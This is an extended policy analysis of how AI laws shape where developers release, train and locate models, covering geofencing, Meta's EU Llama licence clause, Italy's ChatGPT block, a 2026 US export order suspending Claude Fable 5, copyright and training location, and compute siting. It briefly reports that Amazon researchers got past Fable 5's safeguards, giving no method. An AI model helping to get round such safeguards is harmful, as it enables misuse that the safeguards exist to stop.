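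A developer that runs the model on its own servers can combine and repeat these checks. For example, if a customer with an American billing address connects from Milan every day for a year, the developer can ask for proof of residence or close the account. It also has to avoid shutting out an American on holiday there.

A developer that makes a serious effort to exclude Europeans would probably not come under the GDPR or the AI Act just because a few people in Europe used a VPN to reach its model. But geofencing would not excuse an earlier breach, such as unlawfully using Europeans' photographs to train the model.

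Geofencing is much less useful against dangerous misuse, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack has more reason to disguise their location than an ordinary user does. The people a government most wants to exclude are therefore among the most likely to get through.

### Meta's ban on European Llama developers

Meta's Llama models show how a licence can divide a market. In May 2024 Meta announced that it would train models on public posts and photographs from Facebook and Instagram. It sent Europeans more than two billion notifications saying it would use their posts unless they objected, according to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations. Meta delayed the plan in the EU after regulators there objected.

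Meta then said it would withhold future multimodal models from the EU, citing the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". It kept offering text-only models such as Llama 3.1 there. The GDPR protects personal data in written posts as well as in photographs, so the law alone does not explain why Meta treated multimodal models differently.

Meta applied the restriction to Llama 3.2's multimodal models that September. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* recorded at the time that the licence granted no rights to these models to people domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. Hugging Face also blocked downloads of the models from the EU. The smaller text-only models remained available.

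Meta's 2025 *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* contains the same clause. It had a wider effect this time because all the Llama 4 models that Meta released accept images, which left European developers without a text-only version.

The clause does not apply to people who only use a product built on the models. Under the guidance in Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a Boston company can build a photo-search app on Llama 4, let developers in its Munich office work on it and sell it to Germans, but a Munich start-up may not build the same app, even for customers in Boston. If the Boston company runs its German operation through a subsidiary based in the EU, the subsidiary may not help develop or distribute the app either.

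These terms are looser than people first expected. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* reported in 2024 that companies outside the EU would not be able to offer EU customers products built on the models. In the end, European consumers could get such products from abroad, and the terms mainly restricted European companies that wanted to build them.

Unlike a market-access rule, which would treat the Boston and Munich companies alike if both sold in Germany, the clause in Meta's licence treats them differently because of where they are based. A Munich start-up could use Llama 4 if it moved to Boston. The licence therefore gave such companies a reason to move that European law did not, although there is no evidence that any moved for this reason.

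The clause may also do little to keep Meta outside the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines require Meta to have clearly ruled out use in the EU. Meta would struggle to argue that it had, because it expressly allows foreign companies to sell products containing the model there.

In the worked example's terms, a separate European arrangement cost Meta almost nothing, because it needed only a paragraph in a licence and a block on downloads. But these measures cannot keep the weights out of Europe. Someone in Canada can legally download them and post a copy on another website. A programmer in Rome can then download that copy without going through Hugging Face's location check, and run it on a computer that never contacts Meta. Meta confirms in its FAQ that it cannot see what people put into a downloaded model or what comes out.

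If Meta learned of the programmer, it could sue for breach of the licence, but it could not switch the model off. The threat of a lawsuit probably deters established European companies, which have lawyers to read licences and customers who ask which models they use. It is unlikely to deter a hobbyist, let alone a criminal. Geofencing open weights can therefore limit a developer's legal exposure, but a government cannot rely on it to keep a dangerous model out of the country.

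Muse Glimmer has no such restriction, even though Meta trained it partly on information from its own products and services. This fits GovAI's suggestion that European data protection law has become clearer. But it is only one fairly small model, and Meta may have had commercial reasons to choose a more permissive licence.

### Italy's ChatGPT block

People can also get around restrictions on a hosted model, as happened in Italy in 2023. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks that spring. Economists who studied the block found that Italians quickly became more interested in VPNs and similar tools. This shows that people looked for ways around the block, but not how many of ChatGPT's Italian users succeeded.

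The case also shows that AI developers can wait years to find out what data protection law requires of them. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. According to ActuIA, a court in Rome overturned the fine in early 2026 because Ireland's regulator had become OpenAI's lead supervisor in February 2024 and the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, so nearly three years after the block, other developers could still learn little from the case about how to train a chatbot legally.

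### Did any training or safety work move?

In all these cases, companies changed where, when or to whom they released a model. None shows a company moving a training run or a safety team to another country. The GovAI study compares release dates, so it could not have detected such a move.

European rules did affect some training. Meta delayed training on Europeans' posts, and X gave up training Grok on them. Both decisions changed a model's training data, but neither required moving chips or researchers. Meta's licence also lets foreign companies' engineers in the EU keep working with the restricted models.

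Moving a data centre to Texas would not have solved most of these companies' problems, because the regulators objected to the use of Europeans' data or wanted proof that a product for Europeans complied with the law. Delaying a launch was also easier to reverse than moving a laboratory. Google was able to release Bard in the EU within months, once it had satisfied the regulators, without rehiring anyone or rebuilding anything.

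## June 2026: the US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide

In June 2026 every customer of Claude Fable 5 lost access to it because of an order from the developer's own government. The United States had no federal statute on frontier AI safety, so the Commerce Department used export law, which until then had affected AI mainly by restricting chip sales.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

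Anthropic was already in a dispute with Washington. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "all lawful purposes", insisting on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 4 March the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a step that Rosen (2026) calls unprecedented against an American company. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

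In a letter Anthropic received late on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered it to stop every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model unless it first obtained a licence. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The department threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

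Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it disabled them for all customers, although some reports, including Stanciuc's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026), say that only users outside the United States lost access. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

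The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, spoke of a "cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic replied that several weaker models already on the market could do the same things. It later published test results to support this, though it had run the tests itself.

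On 26 June the department allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and access began to return the next day.

### Why Anthropic could not block only foreigners

Developers can use network addresses and billing details to restrict a model by country, though imperfectly, but these don't show a person's nationality. Suppose an American engineer and a French engineer on a US work visa share an internet connection and a company account at a San Francisco company. Under the order, only the American could use Fable 5, but their requests would look the same to Anthropic.

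Anthropic would have had to check each foreigner's immigration status as well as their passport, because the export rules treat lawful permanent residents of the United States like citizens.

Business customers made this harder. Many use the model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. A request from a bank's software might come from any of several thousand employees, or from an automated agent working for one of them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such a rule can cover foreign staff who use a model only indirectly. Anthropic would therefore have had to rely on its customers to check their own staff.

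With several months' notice, it could probably have built a system for this, though it would have lost customers who did not want to send in their documents. It had no such system on 12 June, so D, the cost of separating customers in the worked example, was effectively infinite that evening.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the partial exemption of 26 June covered the trusted organisations it named and their foreign employees. Staff at those organisations therefore did not have to prove their nationality. The exemption also let Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again.

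Until then, as Rozenshtein points out, a control on foreign staff risked excluding some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A French safety researcher at Anthropic could not have regained access by transferring from San Francisco to London, because the restriction depended on nationality, not location. Read literally, it also excluded the non-American staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5 before its launch.

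### Is using a model an export?

American export law requires a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law also treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export".

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. This letter cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. It applied the military intelligence rule to all foreigners, which is partly why ordinary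 users in countries such as Canada lost access.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguished three things that the order might be trying to control.

| What the order might control | Who would lose access | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can reach them | Customers never receive the weights, so this would not justify cutting them off |
| Dangerous answers | Foreigners who could obtain such answers | The government would have to show that the model's filters were inadequate |
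| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Export controls have not traditionally covered the remote use of software |

The letter took the broadest approach, which is also the hardest to defend. The department's export bureau said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

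Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible reply based on distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. If a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities this way, letting it use the model might amount to handing over the technology. The essay finds this unpersuasive because the rules already cover a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

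The government's position has defenders. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that the cautious course is to stop the transfer first and argue about the technical merits later. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence. These are good reasons to want the power to act quickly, but they don't show that Congress had granted a power covering everyone who uses a chatbot.

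The procedure also drew complaints. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent the department a letter with 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, what would persuade the department to lift the order and who would decide. The four included Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the FRONTIER Act. In July the head of the export bureau told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

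An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later without conceding the legal point. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

### What Anthropic agreed to

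In his letter lifting the order, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that the department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

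Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It blocks harmless requests more often too, especially in routine coding. Customers everywhere got the new filter, so an American security decision changed the product for people outside the United States.

Anthropic published a longer list of promises. When a new model significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards and have its staff work alongside the government's testers. It will also quickly tell officials about serious weaknesses in its safeguards and give them computing power for their own research. Some of this is existing practice, since Anthropic had already let the government test models, including Fable 5.

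These commitments go further in some respects than the laws of California and New York, neither of which lets the state test a model before its release. But the commitments bind only one company, and other developers have no published standard for what would lead to a similar order against them.

### Light rules on paper

No federal law required Anthropic to test Fable 5 or get permission to release it, yet the model was subject to the broadest restriction any government placed on a frontier model that year. A government alarmed about a model but without a law designed for the situation will look for another law it can use. Export law let the department act within hours and without a hearing, and it contained no test for deciding when a model is too dangerous to sell.

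The order also affected far more people than a foreign regulator could have reached. When Italy's regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI kept serving users in other countries. The European Commission can take a model off the European market, but Anthropic could still sell it in America. In the worked example, a foreign regulator can cost the laboratory at most the 40 it earns abroad, while the home government can take away all 100. If those are annual revenues, 18 days without any sales would cost the laboratory about 5, more than the 3 it pays to comply with the foreign law. Anthropic presumably lost a smaller share of its revenue, because it could still sell its older models.

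The department would have had much less power over Fable 5 if Anthropic had published the weights, because nobody can switch off downloaded copies.

The order may reflect Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration more than American policy. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. A developer on better terms with the White House might have received an informal request instead. But OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners that month at the government's request, without a published order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal". At least two leading developers therefore had to change a launch because of government demands that were not in any frontier safety statute.

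A statute could have given officials a more precise tool and developers some warning of when it would be used, though it might not have prevented the order, since the Commerce Department would have kept its export powers. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein likewise argues that Congress should set standards and a procedure if the government wants to switch models on and off. A developer may reasonably prefer a stricter law that it can plan around to a lighter one that leaves so much to officials' discretion.

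### Offers from London and Vienna

Foreign governments saw an opportunity in Anthropic's disputes with Washington. Britain acted first, after the Pentagon's designation in March. Officials drew up proposals that included a larger London office and a dual listing of the company's shares in London and the United States. They planned to present these to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, during a visit in late May, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*.

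Anthropic announced in April a move to a new London office with room for 800 people, up from about 200. The British campaign may have helped, but the company had other reasons to expand. Quinn's *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion* quotes its regional head, Pip White, on Britain's "exceptional pool of AI talent". White had also spoken of strong interest from British chief executives. It is unclear whether the listing idea went any further, but in June Anthropic filed paperwork with the American regulator for a stock market listing.

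Even with the larger office, the company remained subject to US orders. Its headquarters stayed in San Francisco, and the June order applied to its British employees in London as well as to foreigners in California.

Austria made a bolder proposal while the order was still in force. Alexander Pröll, its state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to European commissioner Henna Virkkunen suggesting that the EU explore the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic" within its borders. He offered legal certainty, market access, capital and suitable values. Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) notes that he did not explain how this could happen and admitted that people would doubt it was possible.

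Austria released the letter on 28 June, and the US lifted the order two days later. Anthropic did not immediately comment, and no move followed. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* had called the idea unrealistic, noting that the letter only asked for a review and that the Commission was unlikely to act on it.

The Commission focused on getting access to the models. During the first weekend of the order, it said such measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, 2026). On 1 July, the day access to Fable 5 returned, the EU's cybersecurity agency still could not use Mythos, although Anthropic had invited it to (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). Although the EU had the stricter AI law, its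 access to Mythos depended on Anthropic's invitation and Washington's consent.

### What would not move with the company

The argument for Europe is that a company will pay something for predictability. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that the US government's ability to switch off its models could hinder the sale. The worked example allows a rough estimate. If an 18-day shutdown costs the laboratory 5 and has a one in ten chance of happening each year, the expected loss is 0.5 a year. After four years that equals the cost of moving, which was 2. A cautious investor might think the move worthwhile even sooner.

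But this calculation holds only if moving would end the risk. While the order was in force, sending the model's weights to Vienna would have required an export licence. The order also covered reexports, or transfers from one foreign country to another, so the department could have claimed control over a copy already in Europe.

The company would also still need American suppliers. Toma, in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (2026), puts the American share at about three quarters of the world's frontier AI computing power and around 70 percent of Europe's cloud market. Toma argues that a government needs to control only one critical link, such as advanced chips, to keep its influence over a company that has left. Anthropic depends on several such links. Amazon is a major investor and one of its main suppliers of computing power, and American companies own all three outside cloud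 services that offered Fable 5.

Staff and money would also be hard to move. Moving Anthropic's headquarters to Vienna would not move its engineers unless they chose to leave California. According to Toma, private investment in AI is nearly ten times larger in the United States than in the EU. Anthropic also relies on federal contracts, which an administration angry about its departure could cancel.

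Europe has some leverage because American developers count on European revenue to help pay for training. Customers can also switch suppliers more easily than a laboratory can move to another country. An investor cited by The Decoder suggests that European companies run Chinese open-weight models on their own hardware. That would protect them from an American shutdown, but they would depend on Chinese developers continuing to publish their best models.

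European law is also less predictable than Pröll's letter implied, as the dispute over internal deployment and the delayed releases show. Europe's advantage is mainly that a company can normally expect a hearing before a penalty and an appeal after it. These protections could influence where a new laboratory starts or an existing one opens its next office, but in June they were not enough to draw an established American developer away from its suppliers and investors.

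## Copyright: a rule that depends on where training happens

A developer that moves a training run from London to Texas must still meet the AI Act's safety duties before it sells the model in Europe. But the move can change whether it needs permission to copy the training data. Copyright is territorial, so each country's law covers the copying done there. A developer copies works when it downloads them, stores them and loads them into its chips' memory, so if its servers are in Japan, Japanese law governs those copies.

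Copyright therefore works as a place-of-activity rule for training, and a developer can escape a strict version of it by training elsewhere. This can be cheap, because a developer that rents computing power over the internet can choose a foreign data centre for its next run without moving any staff.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

In January 2023 the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, an English company, over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty alleged that Stability had taken millions of photographs from Getty's websites to train the model. Stability accepted that the training had used at least some of Getty's images.

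The dataset, LAION-5B, was a list of 5.85 billion web addresses with captions, so the images had to be downloaded separately. Stability said this had happened outside the United Kingdom, on computers rented from Amazon that stored the images and made temporary copies in their chips' memory. Getty pursued the claim through most of the trial but dropped it just before closing arguments, because it had found no evidence that anyone had trained or developed the model in Britain (Smith, 2025, in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*). The judge made no finding on where the training took place. So no English court has decided whether a company that trains a model in Britain needs a licence for the works it copies.

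Getty's remaining copyright claim was about importing the model. British law stops people from getting around copyright by making physical copies abroad. For example, a bookshop may not import pirated novels if printing them in Britain would have infringed copyright. The rule covers any "article" that is an "infringing copy". Getty argued that making Stable Diffusion in Britain would have infringed its copyright, so importing the finished model did too. If Getty were right, British copyright law would in effect have a market-access rule for models.

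Smith agreed that an article can be intangible, such as a file stored in the cloud, but held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point, even if only briefly. In an earlier case, a memory chip counted as an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held Sony's data. Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained Getty's photographs. The full dataset took up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the early versions took up 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times less. Getty's lawyer warned that companies could do the copying abroad and then import the results. Smith answered that Parliament could not have meant the rule to cover a model that is not itself a copy.

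The ruling depends on Getty's concession that it was not claiming the model had memorised any of Getty's images. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can memorise some training images and produce nearly identical ones, so a claimant with proof of memorisation might do better. That same month, a German court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics. Herzog's *Recent Developments in IP Case Law on Generative AI (6th Update)* (2025) contrasts the English decision with the German court's treatment of model weights as an infringing "fixation". If a model contains copies, copyright owners may have a claim in any country where someone copies or runs it, wherever the developer trained it, but only for the works it has memorised.

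In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the import claim, calling the legal point "novel and important" (Smith, 2025, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case. No ruling seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The appeal does not cover the abandoned training claim.

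### Choosing a training site after Getty

A London start-up that wants to train an image model on photographs it has not licensed can stay in London and copy them on rented servers abroad. Stability was an English company, but that did not bring its training under British copyright law. By contrast, a company established in the EU must follow the GDPR for all its users.

A developer also has to watch what its engineers do. One of the experts in the Getty case said developers typically keep the training dataset on a desktop or laptop during early work. An engineer who downloads part of the dataset to a laptop in London makes a copy in Britain, and a copyright owner could sue over that copy even if the main training run took place in Virginia.

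The start-up must next decide how to supply the model. Smith considered what would follow if she were wrong and a model could be an infringing copy. Downloading the weights to a British computer would then count as importing them, even if a customer did it. Using the model through a website run from foreign servers would not, because the customer never receives a copy.

| Where the developer copies the data and trains | How British customers use the model | Risk of a British copyright claim over training |
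|---|---|---|
| Britain | Either way | The owner can sue over the training copies, and no court has decided whether the claim would succeed |
| Abroad | Through foreign servers | Very low, even if Getty wins its appeal |
| Abroad | By downloading the weights | Low for now, but Getty's appeal could change this |

The start-up would still have to comply with copyright law where it trained. Getty has a parallel case against Stability in the United States, according to Press Gazette (2025). British law would still cover what the model produces for British users. Getty won a narrow trade mark claim because early versions of Stable Diffusion had generated imitations of Getty's watermarks for users in Britain, and where the model was trained made no difference to that claim.

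The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes from the case that AI companies can avoid British copyright law by training abroad. The blog TechnoLlama adds that strict British law can leave British photographers worse off, because they cannot use it against developers who respond by training elsewhere.

### Recital 106: the EU's attempt to close the gap

A 2019 EU directive lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining, which means using computers to analyse large numbers of works. It lets anyone else do the same, including companies, unless the copyright owner has opted out. A newspaper can opt out with a machine-readable notice on its website. A developer that trained its model in a country without opt-outs could ignore the notice and still sell the model in Europe.

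Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires a developer's copyright policy to cover identifying and respecting these opt-outs. Recital 106 says this duty should apply wherever the copying takes place, so that no developer gains an advantage in Europe "by applying lower copyright standards".

The legal scholar João Pedro Quintais doubts that the recital can have this effect. In *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post written after the first draft of the Code of Practice appeared in November 2024, he argues that a recital can explain a law's articles but cannot create new duties. He also argues that EU copyright law does not cover copying done in Texas, so a developer that trained there has complied with that law even if it ignored every European opt-out, and it would be odd to punish it for a breach. He adds that even if a country made the recital binding, a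 developer that ignored it would break the AI Act without infringing copyright. The Commission might then be able to fine the developer, but a photographer could not claim damages.

The opposing view is that the duty is a condition for entering the European market. The EU can make the sale of a product depend on how it was made, as it does for cosmetics tested on animals. Eleonora Rosati, another copyright scholar, goes further and argues that EU law can cover the copying itself if it was essential to a model that people use in Europe. Quintais replies that both copyright law and the AI Act treat training a model and selling it as separate acts.

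Quintais seems to have the better argument on whether training in Texas infringes European copyright. But Article 53 mentions opt-outs and does not limit the duty to training in Europe, so the Commission can reasonably argue that a provider's policy must cover training elsewhere. No enforcement decision seems to have tested this yet.

As a middle way, the legal scholar Alexander Peukert (not the Peukert of the website study) proposes applying the duty to developers that collected data from websites hosted on servers in the EU. Quintais thinks ordinary copyright law already leads to much the same result. Neither approach fully deals with datasets that others compile. LAION, a German non-profit, assembled the list used for Stable Diffusion, but Article 53 does not bind LAION because it does not provide a general-purpose model. A developer that uses such a dataset may struggle to find out which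 owners had opted out.

The Code of Practice avoids part of the dispute, because developers that sign its copyright chapter promise to respect opt-outs when they collect data from the web. Quintais, writing about the first draft, called this "voluntary extraterritoriality" and thought it more promising than the recital. The chapter does not bind Meta or xAI, which did not sign it.

The market-entry reading could have a strong Brussels effect if it prevails. A developer has to exclude opted-out works before training, so unless it trained a second model for Europe, the model it offered everywhere would exclude them. A newspaper in Lyon could then keep its articles out of a model that people use in Ohio.

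### What the EU court's adviser said in November 2026

The EU's Court of Justice has its first major case on generative AI and copyright. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November.

In his *Opinion* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles. He discussed them anyway. In his view, training involves copying, but the limits on copyright exceptions do not require the court to exclude training from the text-and-data-mining exception. If the court agreed, a company could train a commercial model in the EU without a licence as long as it had lawful access to the works and respected opt-outs. That would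 reduce the incentive to train elsewhere.

The opinion does not bind the court, which could decline to answer the training questions. The court might then leave open whether EU copyright law can ever apply to training abroad, which Szpunar also addressed.

The rest of the opinion concerns Gemini's answers, which Szpunar said may breach copyright rules when they use publishers' articles (Reuters, 2026, in *Setback for Google*). An answer that lets people skip the original article can infringe a publisher's rights, and so can collecting text from behind a paywall, although facts remain free to use (Rijo, 2026, in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Szpunar saw no territorial obstacle to applying the press publishers' right to the answers, so Google could not avoid such a rule by training Gemini in another country.

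### From Japan's exception to Britain's consultation

Countries differ in how much copying they allow for commercial training.

| Place | Can a company train on works without a licence? | Can the owner opt out? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Usually, if the purpose is not to enjoy the works' expression and the copying does not unreasonably harm the owner | There is no general opt-out |
| Singapore | Yes, for computational analysis of works it can lawfully access | No, and a contract cannot remove the exception |
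| EU | Probably, for works it can lawfully access | Yes |
| United States | It depends on the facts, under the fair-use doctrine | There is no formal opt-out |
| Britain | No specific exception for commercial training; the existing one covers non-commercial research | The owner does not need to |

Japan's exception took effect in 2019 and Singapore's in 2021, before ChatGPT made these disputes prominent. Japan's exception might not cover a company that trained a model specifically to imitate the pictures in one artist's book, because the company would want the model to reproduce the expression in those pictures.

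American law is less predictable. Courts decide whether copying is fair use by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Another judge ruled for Meta the same week but warned that training could often be unlawful if a model flooded the market with competing works. Anthropic later agreed to settle its case for $1.5 billion. By November 2025, according to TechnoLlama, the prevailing position was that training is fair use unless the developer used pirated collections.

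In September 2026 an appeals court upheld a decision that the AI company Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on material from Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026)). Ross had built a rival product, so the ruling may matter less for general-purpose models. Still, a developer would have more certainty about its training data in Singapore than in California.

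The British government consulted on a new copyright exception between December 2024 and February 2025. It preferred an approach like the EU's, which would allow commercial training unless the owner opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers campaigned against it. Only 3 percent of online survey respondents supported it, while 88 percent wanted developers to need a licence in every case. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures show how strongly the creative industries felt but don't measure public opinion. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option, and it left the law unchanged.

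Parliament had also considered a rule like Recital 106. In January 2025 the House of Lords backed an amendment to require developers whose models had links with Britain to follow British copyright law wherever they trained them. The House of Commons removed it. Such a law would have given photographers a claim that did not depend on where the servers were, but some developers might have responded by withholding models from Britain.

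### Has copyright moved any training?

The law gives companies an incentive to train outside Britain. For a company only choosing where to rent servers for its next training run, going abroad may cost almost nothing, so even a small risk of a lawsuit could rule Britain out.

Showing that developers acted on this incentive is much harder. TechnoLlama writes that no AI developer trains in Britain, and attributes this to the country's lack of a commercial exception or an American-style fair-use rule. The government's consultation paper also linked unclear copyright law to developers' decisions to train elsewhere. But high electricity prices or a shortage of large data centres would drive them abroad too.

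No frontier developer seems to have said publicly that it placed a training run abroad for copyright reasons. This is weak evidence that none did, since saying so could help opponents in court and anger politicians. Internal documents would be more informative, and Smith's judgment quotes several from Stability. In June 2022 employees discussed removing watermarks from the dataset and possibly having to train only on "public domain data". In February 2023 one wrote that the company could not release any of the models it was developing because of problems including copyright. The quoted messages discuss changing the data or holding back models, not moving the training. But Smith chose them to show what Stability knew about its data, so she had no reason to quote messages about the choice of servers.

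Stability said it provided the computing cluster to support academic and non-profit researchers. The original model came largely from researchers at German universities, who used the cluster over the internet. Training abroad protected Stability from a British claim, but the case doesn't show that Stability trained abroad for that reason.

Japan and Singapore offer a better test, because they changed their copyright laws years ago. If copyright strongly influenced where developers train, some leading laboratories should have moved large training runs there. None is known to have done so. The companies behind the strongest models are still mostly American, and Chinese developers lead in open weights, even though American developers have faced dozens of lawsuits and China has no explicit exception for commercial training. But Singapore restricted new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because of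 their demand for land and electricity, so a developer attracted by its copyright law might have had nowhere to train there.

Japan's law may still have had smaller effects, such as helping local companies train models for the Japanese market or persuading a foreign developer to put a minor project there. A permissive law might also matter more when a developer is choosing between two sites with similar electricity prices and equally good access to chips.

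Developers can often reduce the copyright risk without moving training elsewhere. The American ruling against Anthropic concerned pirated books, and a company can avoid that problem by buying the books it trains on. It can also license a newspaper archive or exclude websites whose owners object. Each option costs money, as does using a data centre in a less convenient place.

A developer that moved every training run out of Britain could still keep its safety researchers in London. They could test a finished model on foreign servers without copying the training data in Britain, so copyright gives them little reason to move abroad.

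## Where frontier labs put their computing power and safety researchers

A lab's chips and its researchers don't have to be in the same country. Chips need land and a lot of electricity, while researchers tend to live near universities and other potential employers. A rule can therefore lead a lab to move one without the other, as British copyright law could, so the location of a lab's chips is weak evidence of where its researchers work.

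### Computing power by country

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. All other countries, including the EU's members, Britain, Japan and the Gulf states, share the remaining 18 percent. The estimate is based largely on customs records.

The Chinese figure is the least certain. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, and customs records may miss some of them. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in an older Epoch dataset as lower bounds for a similar reason.

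The United States already led before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published in April 2025, put the American share at about 75 percent and China's at 15. The two estimates use different methods, so they do not show that either share has fallen. Germany, Japan and France were once leaders in scientific supercomputing but had only marginal shares by May 2025. Epoch AI attributes this largely to the growing dominance of big technology companies, most of them American.

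The five largest known AI data centres are all in the United States. The table, from Epoch AI's directory, gives the electrical power available to their computers and their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that could do the same work.

| Site | Companies | Power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic and Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
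| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI and Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. The directory covers 99 sites. Its ranking may soon change, because the record for power capacity in a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

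The location of chips is only a rough guide to where companies train their models. Companies use the same data centres to run experiments and serve customers, and they rarely say where they trained a particular model.

### Power, landlords and chip licences

None of the five sites is in California, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters there. Electricity is a better explanation than California's frontier law, which can hardly be the reason because developers had chosen such sites before it took effect in January 2026. Epoch AI found that at least three of the seven American sites in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, will burn gas on site to avoid the queue for a grid connection. This probably saves time but makes the sites more expensive.

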